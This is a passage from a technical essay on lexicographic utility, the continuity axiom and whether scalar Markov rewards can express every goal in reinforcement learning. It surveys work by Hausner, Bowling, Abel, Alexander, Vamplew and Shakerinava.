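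In the disaster example, we can subtract 500·u₁ from u₂. Disaster then has a second-level utility of 500, plain has 0 and good has 1. Someone who looked only at the second level would now conclude that disaster is by far the best outcome, but the agent makes exactly the same choices as before.

The second level does determine the relative sizes of utility differences between outcomes that tie at the first. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, excellent, which also involves no disaster, and the agent is indifferent between good for certain and a fair coin toss between excellent and plain. Then in every version of u₂, excellent is twice as far above plain as good is.

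Adding any positive multiple of u₂ to u₁ reverses some of the agent's preferences. If we replace u₁ with u₁ + 0.01·u₂, option A's first entry becomes −0.001 + 0.00999, or about 0.009, and option B's is 0. A now ranks above B, although the agent prefers B. A small enough multiple would rank these two correctly but fail for some smaller chance of disaster.

In *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, Nakamura (2000) gives an example in which absorption turns a nonlinear criterion into a linear one. An investor prefers the gamble with the higher average payout and, if the averages are equal, the one with the lower variance. Variance is the average of the squared payouts minus the square of the average payout. The subtracted term keeps variance from being an expected utility, but it is the same for any two gambles with equal averages. The investor's preferences therefore have the lexicographic utility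 (x, −x²), where x is the payout. This investor prefers a certain $10 to a fair coin toss between $0 and $20. If the higher prize is $20.02, the average rises to $10.01 and the investor takes the gamble.

The uniqueness rule requires the number of levels to be as small as possible. Repeating a level never changes the order, so (u₁, u₁, u₂) and (u₁, u₂, u₂) represent the same preferences. But in the disaster example u₂ is not a multiple of u₁ plus a constant, so no matrix of the required form turns the first list into the second. Blume and colleagues omit this condition when they state the rule. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) include it in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* and also show that the preferences determine the smallest number of levels.

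To find that number, we compare the sizes of improvements. Getting X instead of Y is infinitely more important than getting S instead of T if, for every positive probability p,

pX + (1 − p)T ≻ pY + (1 − p)S.

In words, even a tiny chance of the first improvement outweighs a nearly certain chance of the second. We can test this with disaster to plain as the first improvement and plain to good as the second. The left side is then plain for certain, and the right side gives disaster with probability p and good otherwise. The agent prefers the left side for every p above zero, so avoiding disaster is infinitely more important than getting good instead of plain.

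Two improvements belong to the same class if neither is infinitely more important than the other. For instance, the step from disaster to good is in the same class as the step from disaster to plain. The smallest possible number of levels is the number of classes, which is two in the disaster example. In 1971, Fishburn also derived the hierarchy from classes of preference intervals, where an interval runs from a worse option to a better one.

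### Infinitely many outcomes

The proof by successive separation works only in finitely many dimensions, and lotteries over infinitely many outcomes need infinitely many. Hausner used a more general setting called a mixture space, which is any set with an operation that mixes two members in given proportions and obeys four rules. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas list the rules in a modern form in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021). The order in which we name the two members doesn't matter, as long as each keeps its weight. Mixing something with itself changes nothing. If mixing X with Z gives the same result as mixing Y with Z in the same proportions, and X and Y have positive weight, then X and Y are the same. Finally, a mixture of mixtures depends only on the total weight of each ingredient.

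Lotteries obey all four rules. The third, cancellation, fails if we record which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Mixing "apple" with "banana" then gives "apple or banana", and so does mixing "apple or banana" with "banana". In 1953, the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a version of the expected utility theorem that does not require cancellation. Hausner's theorem does require it, according to Blume and colleagues.

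A mixture space with cancellation fits inside a vector space. *An embedding of a utility space in an ordered vector space*, published by the RAND Corporation, proves this in a way that turns mixtures into weighted averages and preserves the order of preference. The idea is similar to the arrows in the finite proof. McCarthy and colleagues (2017) take all differences X − Y between members of the set and all their positive multiples, which together form a vector space. Every preference relation that satisfies independence gives exactly one ordering of this space that is compatible with addition and multiplication by positive numbers.

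Hausner and Wendel had proved that every complete ordering of this kind is lexicographic if we treat equally preferred vectors as the same vector. Each vector has a real number at every level, and there may be infinitely many levels. McCarthy and colleagues extended the result to preferences on any convex set, which is a set of vectors that contains every weighted average of its members.

Some preferences do need infinitely many levels. Suppose there is an endless list of possible harms, h₁, h₂, h₃, …, and one harmless outcome. An agent first minimises the chance of h₁, then the chance of h₂, then that of h₃, and so on. If pᵢ is the chance of harm number i, a lottery has the vector

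(−p₁, −p₂, −p₃, …).

These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. But avoiding each harm is infinitely more important than avoiding the next, so no finite number of levels can represent them.

A hierarchy can also have no most important level. Suppose a list of prizes never ends, and any chance of a later prize outweighs all the earlier ones. To compare two different lotteries, the agent finds the last prize whose probability differs between them and chooses the lottery more likely to give that prize. Such a prize always exists if each lottery has only finitely many possible results.

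The proof by successive separation can't begin here. Suppose a linear utility never falls with an improvement, and set the utility of getting nothing at 0. The second prize must then be worth at least a thousand times as much as the first, and the same holds for every other multiple, so the first prize must be worth 0. The same reasoning applies to every other prize. The only linear utility that never falls with an improvement is therefore a constant, which doesn't distinguish between any of the prizes. McCarthy and colleagues prove that every way of ordering levels, with or without a first or last one, occurs for some preferences that satisfy the axioms.

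*Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) shows that a stronger independence axiom rules out the endless list of prizes. The axiom applies to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. If we replace each lottery in such a mixture with one that is at least as good, the new mixture must be at least as good as the original. If one of the replacements with positive probability is also strictly better, the new mixture must be strictly better.

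Suppose a lottery W gives the first prize with probability ½, the second with ¼, the third with ⅛ and so on. W is better than any single prize, because it always offers some chance of a later one. If we replace every prize in W with W, each replacement is an improvement, so the result should be better than W. But the result is a lottery whose only prize is W, which is the same as W. An agent that satisfies Russell's axiom therefore can't have preferences like these.

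Russell's axiom still allows the endless list of harms, because the list has a most important level. Russell proves that preferences satisfy his axiom exactly when they have a lexicographic utility with bounded values and well-ordered levels, meaning that every nonempty set of levels has a first one. There can still be infinitely many levels, and some can come after an infinite sequence of others.

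A theorem that guarantees finitely many levels needs an additional axiom. Hausner noted that the number of levels is finite if the mixture space has finitely many dimensions, but Nakamura points out that in other cases Hausner's method doesn't show how many levels there are. Fishburn gave the first axiom for finitely many levels. Nakamura objects that it does not refer directly to preferences, and gives one that does. For at most two levels, Nakamura's axiom is that if W ≻ X ≻ Y ≻ Z and every mixture of W and Y is better than X, then some mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. Here, every mixture gives both of its lotteries positive probability.

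The first condition means that getting W instead of X is infinitely more important than getting X instead of Y. Under the axiom, getting X instead of Y then cannot be infinitely more important than getting Y instead of Z. The endless list of prizes violates this axiom. Let W, X and Y be the third, second and first prizes, and let Z be nothing. Any chance of the third prize outweighs the second, and any chance of the second outweighs the first. Nakamura has a similar axiom for each whole number n. This axiom and Hausner's other axioms all hold if and only if n levels are enough.

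### Dropping independence or completeness

Lexicographic vectors can also represent preferences that violate independence, but the entries are then not expected utilities. Chipman (1960) proved in *The Foundations of Utility* that any complete and transitive preference relation, on any set of options, can be represented by lexicographically ordered vectors of real numbers. The vectors may have infinitely many entries.

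The yes-or-no questions from the previous section give a simple way to construct such vectors. For each option Z, we ask whether an option is at least as good as Z, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. We put the questions in a well-ordered sequence, which is always possible if we accept the axiom of choice. Any two options with different answers then have a first question on which they differ. If X ≻ Y, then X gets a 1 wherever Y does. Their answers also differ when we ask whether an option is at least as good as X, since X is and Y isn't. So at the first question on which they differ, X has a 1 and Y has a 0.

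This works even when countably many questions aren't enough, so it also covers Fishburn's example with two outcomes and no utility function.

Such a vector gives little information about how the agent treats risk. When the entries of two options average ½, the entry for a fair coin toss between them can still be 0 or 1. In Hausner's vectors, each entry for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' entries, so the utilities of the outcomes determine the vector of every lottery. McCarthy and colleagues argue that this averaging is exactly what independence contributes. Even incomplete preferences can be represented by families of lexicographic vectors without independence, but the entries are linear only if independence holds.

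Their main theorem in 2017 keeps independence but drops completeness and continuity. It assumes the preference relation is transitive and each option is at least as good as itself. Independence then holds if and only if there is a family of lexicographic utilities such that X ≿ Y exactly when X ranks at least as high as Y under every utility in the family.

For example, a town wants to avoid both fires and floods but has no view on which is worse. We can represent its preferences with two lexicographic utilities, one that minimises the chance of fire first and then flood, and one that minimises the chance of flood first and then fire. Plan X has a 1% chance of fire and a 2% chance of flood, and plan Y has a 2% chance of fire and a 1% chance of flood. The first utility ranks X higher and the second ranks Y higher, so the town neither prefers one plan to the other nor is indifferent between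 them. Plan Z has a 1% chance of fire and a 3% chance of flood. Both utilities rank X above Z, so the town prefers X to Z.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had claimed, without giving details, that dropping the completeness axiom, which they called "very dubious", would lead to a utility with several dimensions. This differs from Hausner's vector utility, which comes from dropping only continuity. Without completeness, one option is preferred to another only when several utilities agree. Hausner's utilities have a fixed order of priority, so any two options can be compared.

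In their 2021 paper, McCarthy and colleagues show that a family of ordinary real-valued linear utilities can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy a common form of continuity, if the mixture space has countably many dimensions. They also show that every mixture space with uncountably many dimensions has such preferences that no such family can represent.

### A single number that is not real

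As with pairs of goods, we can use an infinitesimal ε to combine the two levels of a lexicographic utility into a single number, u₁ + ε·u₂. In the disaster example, disaster then has utility −1, plain has 0 and good has ε. Option A's expected utility is −0.001 + 0.999ε. This is negative, so A ranks below B, whose expected utility is 0.

We can also multiply all the utilities by the infinite number 1/ε, which gives disaster a utility of −1/ε, plain 0 and good 1. These are the utilities of an expected utility maximiser whose penalty L for disaster is infinite. The agent would accept a chance of disaster for the sake of good if that chance were below 1/(1 + L). This break-even chance now exists, but it is infinitesimal and not a real number, so the agent refuses the gamble at every positive real chance of disaster.

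Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, uses the hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones and follow the same rules of arithmetic. He starts with a set of outcomes over which the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then adds outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, where any chance of each one outweighs everything before it. The original outcomes keep ordinary real utilities, and xₖ gets the utility Iᵏ, where I is a fixed infinite number, so each added outcome is worth infinitely more than the one before.

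Herzberg suggests military strategy as an application, since a commander may risk all supplies to save soldiers and nearly everything to win the war. His main historical example is Pascal's wager, in which any positive probability of salvation outweighs all worldly goods.

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove a much more general result, which covers infinitely many levels too. Their numbers are sums of powers of ε with real coefficients, such as

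3 + 2ε − 5ε².

We add and multiply these series as we would polynomials. The exponents can be whole numbers or come from other ordered systems in which we can add and subtract, but the exponents in any one series must be well-ordered. A series is positive if its first nonzero coefficient is positive. We therefore compare two series lexicographically, using the coefficients of the first power of ε at which they differ.

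Pedersen and Alexander show that every vector space with a complete ordering of Hausner and Wendel's kind fits inside such a number system, preserving its order and addition. We can assign the utility −εⁱ to harm number i in the endless list of harms, and ε⁻ⁱ to prize number i in the endless list of prizes, so that each prize is infinitely more valuable than the one before. If no positive vector is infinitely larger than another, the exponent 0 is enough, the numbers are the real numbers, and the theorem reduces to a result Otto Hölder published in 1901, a foundation of the theory of measurement.

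These number systems are fields, so we can multiply and divide their elements as well as add them, whereas vectors in lexicographic order have no built-in multiplication. Multiplication matters when probabilities, as well as utilities, can be infinitesimal, because an expected utility is a sum of utilities multiplied by their probabilities.

Pedersen and Alexander apply their theorem to gambles whose payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world. Following Bruno de Finetti, they require preferences to be coherent, which roughly means that no finite combination of exchanges the agent is willing to make would leave it worse off in some states and better off in none. They prove that any coherent preferences, even incomplete ones, can be extended to complete coherent preferences. Complete coherent preferences over a vector space of gambles have an expected utility with values in a field that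 contains the real numbers.

Suppose, for instance, that a lottery has infinitely many tickets, all equally likely to win. If probabilities must be real numbers, each ticket has probability zero, because any positive probability would add up to more than one over enough tickets. A free ticket would then be worth nothing. In Pedersen and Alexander's theory, the probability can be a positive infinitesimal, so an agent can prefer having a ticket to having none.

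## What does the reward hypothesis assume, and where does continuity enter?

The reward hypothesis is false if the preferences in the disaster example count as a goal, because no scalar reward represents them. Researchers have also found goals that scalar reward can't express for reasons unrelated to strict priority. Bowling and colleagues separate these reasons by listing the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

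### Goals as preferences over histories

At each step, an agent receives an observation and takes an action, which together form a transition. A finite sequence of transitions is a history. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. In one of their examples, a self-driving taxi runs between an airport and a university. Its history might record what its cameras saw and how it steered at each moment, and a goal for the taxi ranks any two lotteries over such histories.

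This definition doesn't mention an environment, so the goal is the same in every environment. The environment and the agent's policy together determine which lottery over histories the agent faces. Earlier work had defined a goal as a ranking of policies in one particular environment. Bowling and colleagues object that achieving such a goal may only require carrying out the policy that the goal specifies. This would take little computation, and therefore little intelligence as McCarthy defined it.

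Preferences over policies then follow from preferences over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the lottery over histories it produces is always at least as good as the other's. An agent can therefore prefer a policy that does worse for the first thousand steps.

The phrase "cumulative sum" also needs a definition. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor depend on the transition, so that the return of a history with transitions t₁, t₂ and t₃ is

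r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

If γ is the same for every transition, this is the usual return. If γ is 0 for some transition, nothing after that transition counts, as when a game ends.

Stated precisely, the reward hypothesis is that for every goal, there are functions r and γ whose expected returns rank policies in the same order as the goal does. The same results apply when the goal belongs to a designer instead of the agent, except that the histories then consist of the designer's observations, which can include things the agent doesn't see.

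### What the four axioms give

If a goal satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and the goal ranks lotteries by expected utility. We can then define the reward for a transition t after a history h as the resulting change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

If the empty history has utility 0, the rewards along a history add up to its utility, because every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. Expected cumulative reward therefore equals expected utility, so the hypothesis holds without further conditions.

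However, this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent wants exactly one cup of coffee, so histories with one cup have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. The first cup then brings a reward of 1, the second a reward of −1, and later cups 0. Computing these rewards requires remembering how many cups the agent has had. Other goals would require a complete memory of the past, which may be more than any bounded agent or observer can manage. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

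### Temporal γ-indifference

A Markov reward imposes a fifth condition on preferences. If r and γ represent a goal, the utility of a transition t followed by a history h is

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Now let A and B be two lotteries over what happens after t. The reward r(t) is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t in front of both lotteries multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). The difference may shrink or vanish, but it can't change sign.

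To turn this into an axiom, we have to state it in terms of preferences alone. We can move the negative terms to the other side, which gives

u(tA) + γ(t)u(B) = u(tB) + γ(t)u(A).

After we divide by 1 + γ(t), the weights on each side add up to one, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two lotteries:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] tA + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] tB + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

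Bowling and colleagues call this condition temporal γ-indifference. It must hold for all lotteries A and B and every transition t, with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

For example, let A be a feast, B a snack and t an hour's wait. If γ(t) is 1, both weights are ½, so a fair coin decides between the feast and the snack, and the agent doesn't care which of them comes after the wait. If γ(t) is 0.9, the weights are 10/19 and 9/19. The agent is then indifferent between a 10/19 chance of a delayed feast, with an immediate snack otherwise, and a 9/19 chance of an immediate feast, with a delayed snack otherwise. The delayed feast has to be slightly more likely than the immediate one to make up for the wait.

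The Markov reward theorem states that a goal satisfies these five axioms if and only if there exist a Markov reward r and a discount function γ such that u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) and expected utility ranks all lotteries as the goal does. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number.

We have derived the fifth axiom from the existence of a Markov reward. To prove the converse, we take the utility function u that the first four axioms provide, set the utility of the empty history to 0, and define r(t) as u(t). Applying the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B then gives the required formula, u(th) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

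The goal of drinking exactly one cup of coffee violates the fifth axiom. Before the first cup, drinking a cup is better than not drinking one, but afterwards the preference reverses, and no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal. The goal of drinking at least one cup satisfies the axiom. It can be represented by giving the transition where a cup is drunk a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0, so that nothing afterwards counts, and giving all other transitions a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1.

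This theorem builds on two earlier papers. In 2019, Pitis compared the usual objectives of reinforcement learning with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and argued that a fixed discount factor can't capture every preference we might consider rational. Pitis added three axioms to the original four and derived a discount factor that depends on the state and action. In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh gave axioms that are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward when the environment is an MDP without rewards. One of them, memorylessness, requires that A ≿ B if and only if tA ≿ tB.

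Bowling and colleagues show that, given the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if discount factors may exceed 1. The equivalence fails if a discount factor can also be 0, which they allow. For example, the agent that wants at least one cup becomes indifferent to everything after the first cup, so its preferences are not memoryless.

### Sorting the counterexamples

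The known counterexamples violate different conditions, and the remedies differ as well.

| Goal | Condition it violates | What can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a particular action in a state the agent never reaches | Preferences over policies depend only on histories | No function of what happens |
| Take a different action in each of two states | Temporal γ-indifference | Scalar reward with a richer state |
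| Pursue justice and mercy without ranking them | Completeness | A family of utilities |
| Get a high average return with low variance | Independence | A function of the whole lottery |
| Avoid disaster first, then seek good | Continuity | Hausner's vectors |

The first two come from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each kind, they prove that some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result informally as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state and two actions,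 we can express any set of acceptable policies by giving the acceptable actions a reward of 1 and the others 0.

The steady-state counterexample has two states, and Bob starts in the left one. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. But if Bob takes action 2 on the left, he never reaches the right-hand state, so the policy that takes action 2 in both states produces exactly the same histories. Every reward function therefore gives the two policies the same expected return. If preferences over policies depend only on the histories those policies produce, Alice can't prefer one to the other. This hardly seems a weakness of scalar reward, since no other measure of what happens could distinguish the policies either.

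The entailment counterexample is more interesting. Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each of two states and doesn't mind which action he takes where. Suppose Bob alternates between the states whatever he does. Let V(1, 2) be the expected return of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. Then

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2),

because each side includes the rewards for both actions in both states. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones. A similar task on a grid is to keep moving in one direction, whichever it is.

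Alice's preference between the actions in the second state reverses depending on what Bob did in the first state. This violates the fifth axiom for the same reason that the goal of exactly one cup of coffee does. Scalar reward can still express the task if the state includes Bob's previous action.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the proportion they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They tested each set with a linear programming algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time if one exists and otherwise reports that none does.

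Incomparable values violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions happiness and justice, and more ordinary pairs such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Hausner's vectors don't help here because their lexicographic order ranks every pair of options. As with the town that fears both fires and floods, we need a family of utilities.

Risk-sensitive goals can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov policy can't do this, because its choice can't depend on the first reward.

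They attribute this failure to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. A scalar reward can then produce the best policy in this example, but the goal itself also violates independence. Suppose the agent scores each option by its average return minus three times the variance. It prefers a certain return of 2 to a certain return of 1. If we mix each option half and half with a certain return of 1, the first becomes a fair coin toss between 2 and 1, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The second is still a certain return of 1, which scores 1. The agent now prefers the second option, and enlarging the state cannot restore independence.

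### Strict priority violates only continuity

We can extend the disaster example to many steps to see which condition strict priority violates. Each transition is now either good, plain or a disaster. The agent prefers the lottery with the lower expected number of disasters. If two lotteries are equal in this respect, it prefers the one with the higher expected number of good transitions.

These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, because they have a lexicographic utility. They also satisfy temporal γ-indifference with γ = 1. If a fair coin decides between A and B, putting t before A is as good as putting it before B, because either way t adds half its disasters and half its good transitions to the expected totals. Continuity fails, as it did with a single step, but it is the only one of the five axioms that does. Without it we get Hausner's vectors. A richer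 state wouldn't help, since the reward already depends only on the latest transition.

Continuity supplies the break-even probabilities that determine the size of each reward. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs the reward from an agent's preferences. It sorts the transitions and two-step histories from worst to best. For each one, it then searches for the probability that makes a gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good, stopping when successive estimates are close enough.

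In the disaster example, there is no such probability for the plain outcome. If we search for one by repeatedly halving the interval that could contain it, the agent refuses the gamble at a ½ chance of good, at ¾, at ⅞ and so on. If we stopped after ten steps, at 1023/1024, we would conclude that disaster is 1,023 times as far below plain as good is above it. An agent with this reward would accept the gamble whenever the chance of disaster was below 1 in 1,024. The size of the penalty would depend on when we stopped searching, not on how much the agent wants to avoid disaster.

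None of the counterexamples in the 2021 paper involves continuity. Such cases are hard to find in its framework because it considers only deterministic policies in a finite environment, which leaves finitely many policies to rank. If an agent ranks them lexicographically by two expected returns, a weighted sum of the returns gives the same ranking when the weight on the first is large enough. The weight needed depends on the environment. For example, if the first return penalizes disasters, the penalty must be larger where the chance of disaster is smaller.

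Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that some tasks can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments but not by a single reward function in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will face before she can choose a reward. Bowling and colleagues define goals over all lotteries of histories, including those with arbitrarily small chances of disaster. No finite weight is large enough for all of these lotteries, which is why their axioms include continuity.

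### The Archimedean trap

In *The Archimedean trap*, Samuel Alexander (2020) argues that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards probably won't lead to artificial general intelligence, because a general intelligence could attempt tasks whose rewards real numbers can't represent. His argument begins with the idea that some things are significantly better than others. He calls a real-valued measure accurate if there is a fixed number r > 0 such that one thing is significantly better than another exactly when its measure is higher by at least r.

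Suppose there is an endless sequence of songs x₀, x₁, x₂, …, each significantly more beautiful than the one before, and a song y that is significantly more beautiful than all of them. If an accurate measure must score a significantly more beautiful song at least r higher, for some fixed r > 0, then xₙ scores at least nr above x₀. For a large enough n, xₙ would score above y even though y is more beautiful, so no accurate measure exists.

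The proof is correct, but the example doesn't require strict priority. We can give the songs in the sequence utilities of 0, ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and give y a utility of 2. These numbers rank all the songs correctly, and an agent that maximises their expected value satisfies continuity. For instance, it is indifferent between x₁ and a gamble that gives y with probability ¼ and x₀ otherwise. Alexander acknowledges that real numbers can preserve the order, but he considers them misleading because the gaps between successive songs shrink towards zero.

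Whether they mislead depends on the agent's preferences over lotteries. Suppose the agent is indifferent between each song in the sequence and a fair coin toss between the songs on either side of it. Then the steps are equal, and the utilities must be 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose also that y is better than every song in the sequence. For any chance p, choose n greater than 1/p. A chance p of xₙ, with x₀ otherwise, is better than x₁, and the same chance of y is better still. So y has strict priority, and continuity fails. But calling each song significantly better than the last doesn't imply that the steps are equal.

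Alexander also imagines an agent that writes mathematical theories and receives rewards for their logical strength. Each theory in an endless sequence proves the consistency of the previous one, and a further theory is stronger than all of them. This example avoids disputes about beauty, but the argument has the same gap, because rewards that rise by ever smaller amounts can rank the theories correctly unless we add an assumption about how the agent compares gambles.

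Alexander's medical example comes closer to strict priority. He cites a survey by Wirth and colleagues, which notes that a cancer patient's death "should be avoided at any cost" but that an infinitely negative reward breaks the usual algorithms. Taken literally, "at any cost" makes this the same as the disaster example. Alexander then adds an endless sequence of ever worse procedures, all better than killing the patient. That sequence is unnecessary if any chance of death outweighs every other consideration, and it isn't sufficient on its own, for the same reason as with the songs.

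In his last example, an agent chooses between two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses, and so on, with no reward in between. If we replace the infinite reward with a million, an agent that always presses blue and one that always presses red will each have collected 25 million after 25 million presses. From then on the red agent is always ahead, although blue would be the better choice with infinite rewards.

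This example involves strict priority, since one blue reward outweighs any number of red ones, but a scalar can still rank all the finite histories correctly when no chance is involved. The formula we used for pairs of whole numbers, m + n/(n + 1), applies here with m as the number of blue rewards and n as the number of red presses. Each blue reward then adds 1, and the nth red press adds 1/(n(n + 1)). The value of a red press depends on how often the agent has pressed red, but the original rewards already depend on how often it has pressed blue.

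The formula fails once we add chance. Under strict priority, a one-in-ten chance of a blue reward is better than a guaranteed red press, but the formula gives the chance a value of 0.1 and the first red press a value of ½.

Alexander suggests either learning from preferences without numerical rewards or using other number systems. Series in powers of ε would be enough for the cancer patient example. He considers the surreal numbers, a much larger system that contains these series, the most promising for general intelligence, though hardly practical.

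### Is scalar reward enough?

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed a different hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. They meant scalar rewards, and wrote that these can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They saw methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

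Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vectors are the general case, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. They point out that a scalar can't represent a lexicographic order, which is true over a continuum of options. But this doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' claim about intelligence, which doesn't require every goal to have a scalar reward. An agent may become intelligent by maximising some scalar reward even if other goals have none.

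Most of the examples in the reply involve trade-offs rather than strict priorities. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy and the risk of harm, and an animal has to balance hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues note that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three runs score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to one, either the first or the second run gets at least 5, while the third always gets 4, so no weighted sum selects the third.

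A scalar reward that isn't a weighted sum can still be highest for the third run, (4, 4). For example, multiplying the two scores at the end of each run gives 0, 0 and 16. A scalar fails only if the agent's preferences over lotteries violate one of the axioms. Suppose the agent prefers (4, 4) to each of the other runs, but prefers a fair coin toss between the other two to (4, 4) because the toss averages (5, 5). These preferences violate independence, and a lexicographic vector of expected utilities couldn't represent them either.

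Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change and can explain which trade-off led to a decision. They worry about safety too. Silver and colleagues had imagined that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might develop general intelligence, and Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. These are reasons to keep objectives separate even when a suitable scalar reward exists, since people may be unable to write it down correctly.

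*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* takes a more moderate position. Abel and colleagues reject the field's focus on environments over agents and its view of learning as the search for a solution, but they keep the reward hypothesis as a useful starting point. They ask researchers to recognise that anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms. Their examples of what this excludes concern completeness and independence, not continuity.

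Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that the goals of living things violate the same two axioms. They say completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. But the axiom concerns one agent's preferences over its own possible histories, so a grasshopper can have complete preferences even if no one can rank it against grass. They also think survival rules out a complete ranking because it is a threshold to satisfy. But a threshold does give a complete ranking, with everything viable in one class and everything else in another.

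Their case against independence is stronger. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death at or below 1%. Foraging all day carries a 2% risk, so the animal prefers to rest. If a coin toss decides between foraging and resting, the risk is only 1%, and the animal prefers the toss to resting because it offers a chance of food. Mixing both options with rest has reversed the preference. Hamidi and Deacon concede that having several drives is not in itself a problem for scalar reward. A fixed function can combine the drives, and the state can include whatever determines their relative importance.

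Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. On this view, asking whether scalar rewards are enough means asking which preferences they can express. The answer depends on both the rewards and how we combine them into a value.

None of these replies is mainly about continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom, extends Hausner's theorem to MDPs, and gives a condition under which preferences require a two-dimensional reward.

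## What does reward look like when continuity is dropped?

Without continuity, the reward for a transition becomes a vector and the discount factor becomes a matrix. Shakerinava and colleagues derived this from Hausner's theorem in a 2025 NeurIPS paper. They call an MDP with such rewards a lexicographic MDP. Its agent compares policies by the lexicographic order of their expected returns, which are also vectors.

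Some preferences that satisfy the preprint's axioms need infinitely many levels, contrary to its theorem that finitely many are always enough. The preprint also proves that an optimal policy exists, but under assumptions that exclude its main example, an agent that puts safety first. That agent has an optimal policy too, but it requires a different proof.

### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and colleagues call a transition an event. If e is an event and τ is a finite sequence of events, e·τ is e followed by τ. The agent has preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite sequences of events, including the empty sequence. If A is a lottery, e·A is the same lottery with e added to the front of every outcome.

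Under memorylessness, an event either leaves the agent's preferences about the future unchanged, so that e·A ≿ e·B exactly when A ≿ B, or makes the agent indifferent between all futures. An event of the second kind is terminal, like the end of a game. For example, someone with memoryless preferences who prefers a quiet evening to a party will still prefer it after a good day at work or a bad one, though the difference may matter more to them on some days than on others.

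The 2022 version of the axiom did not allow terminal events. Under the wider version, which does, the agent that wants at least one cup of coffee counts as memoryless, but the agent that wants exactly one still does not.

### From a change of units to a matrix

Suppose for now that continuity holds, so that the agent has a linear utility u, and set the utility of the empty sequence to 0. Take an event e that isn't terminal and define a second function v by

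v(τ) = u(e·τ).

This is the utility of τ when e comes first. It is also linear, because putting e in front of a lottery changes what the outcomes are but not how likely they are. By memorylessness, v ranks lotteries exactly as u does. But two linear utilities for the same preferences can differ only in their zero and their unit. So v must equal u multiplied by some positive number γ(e), plus some number r(e):

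u(e·τ) = r(e) + γ(e)u(τ).

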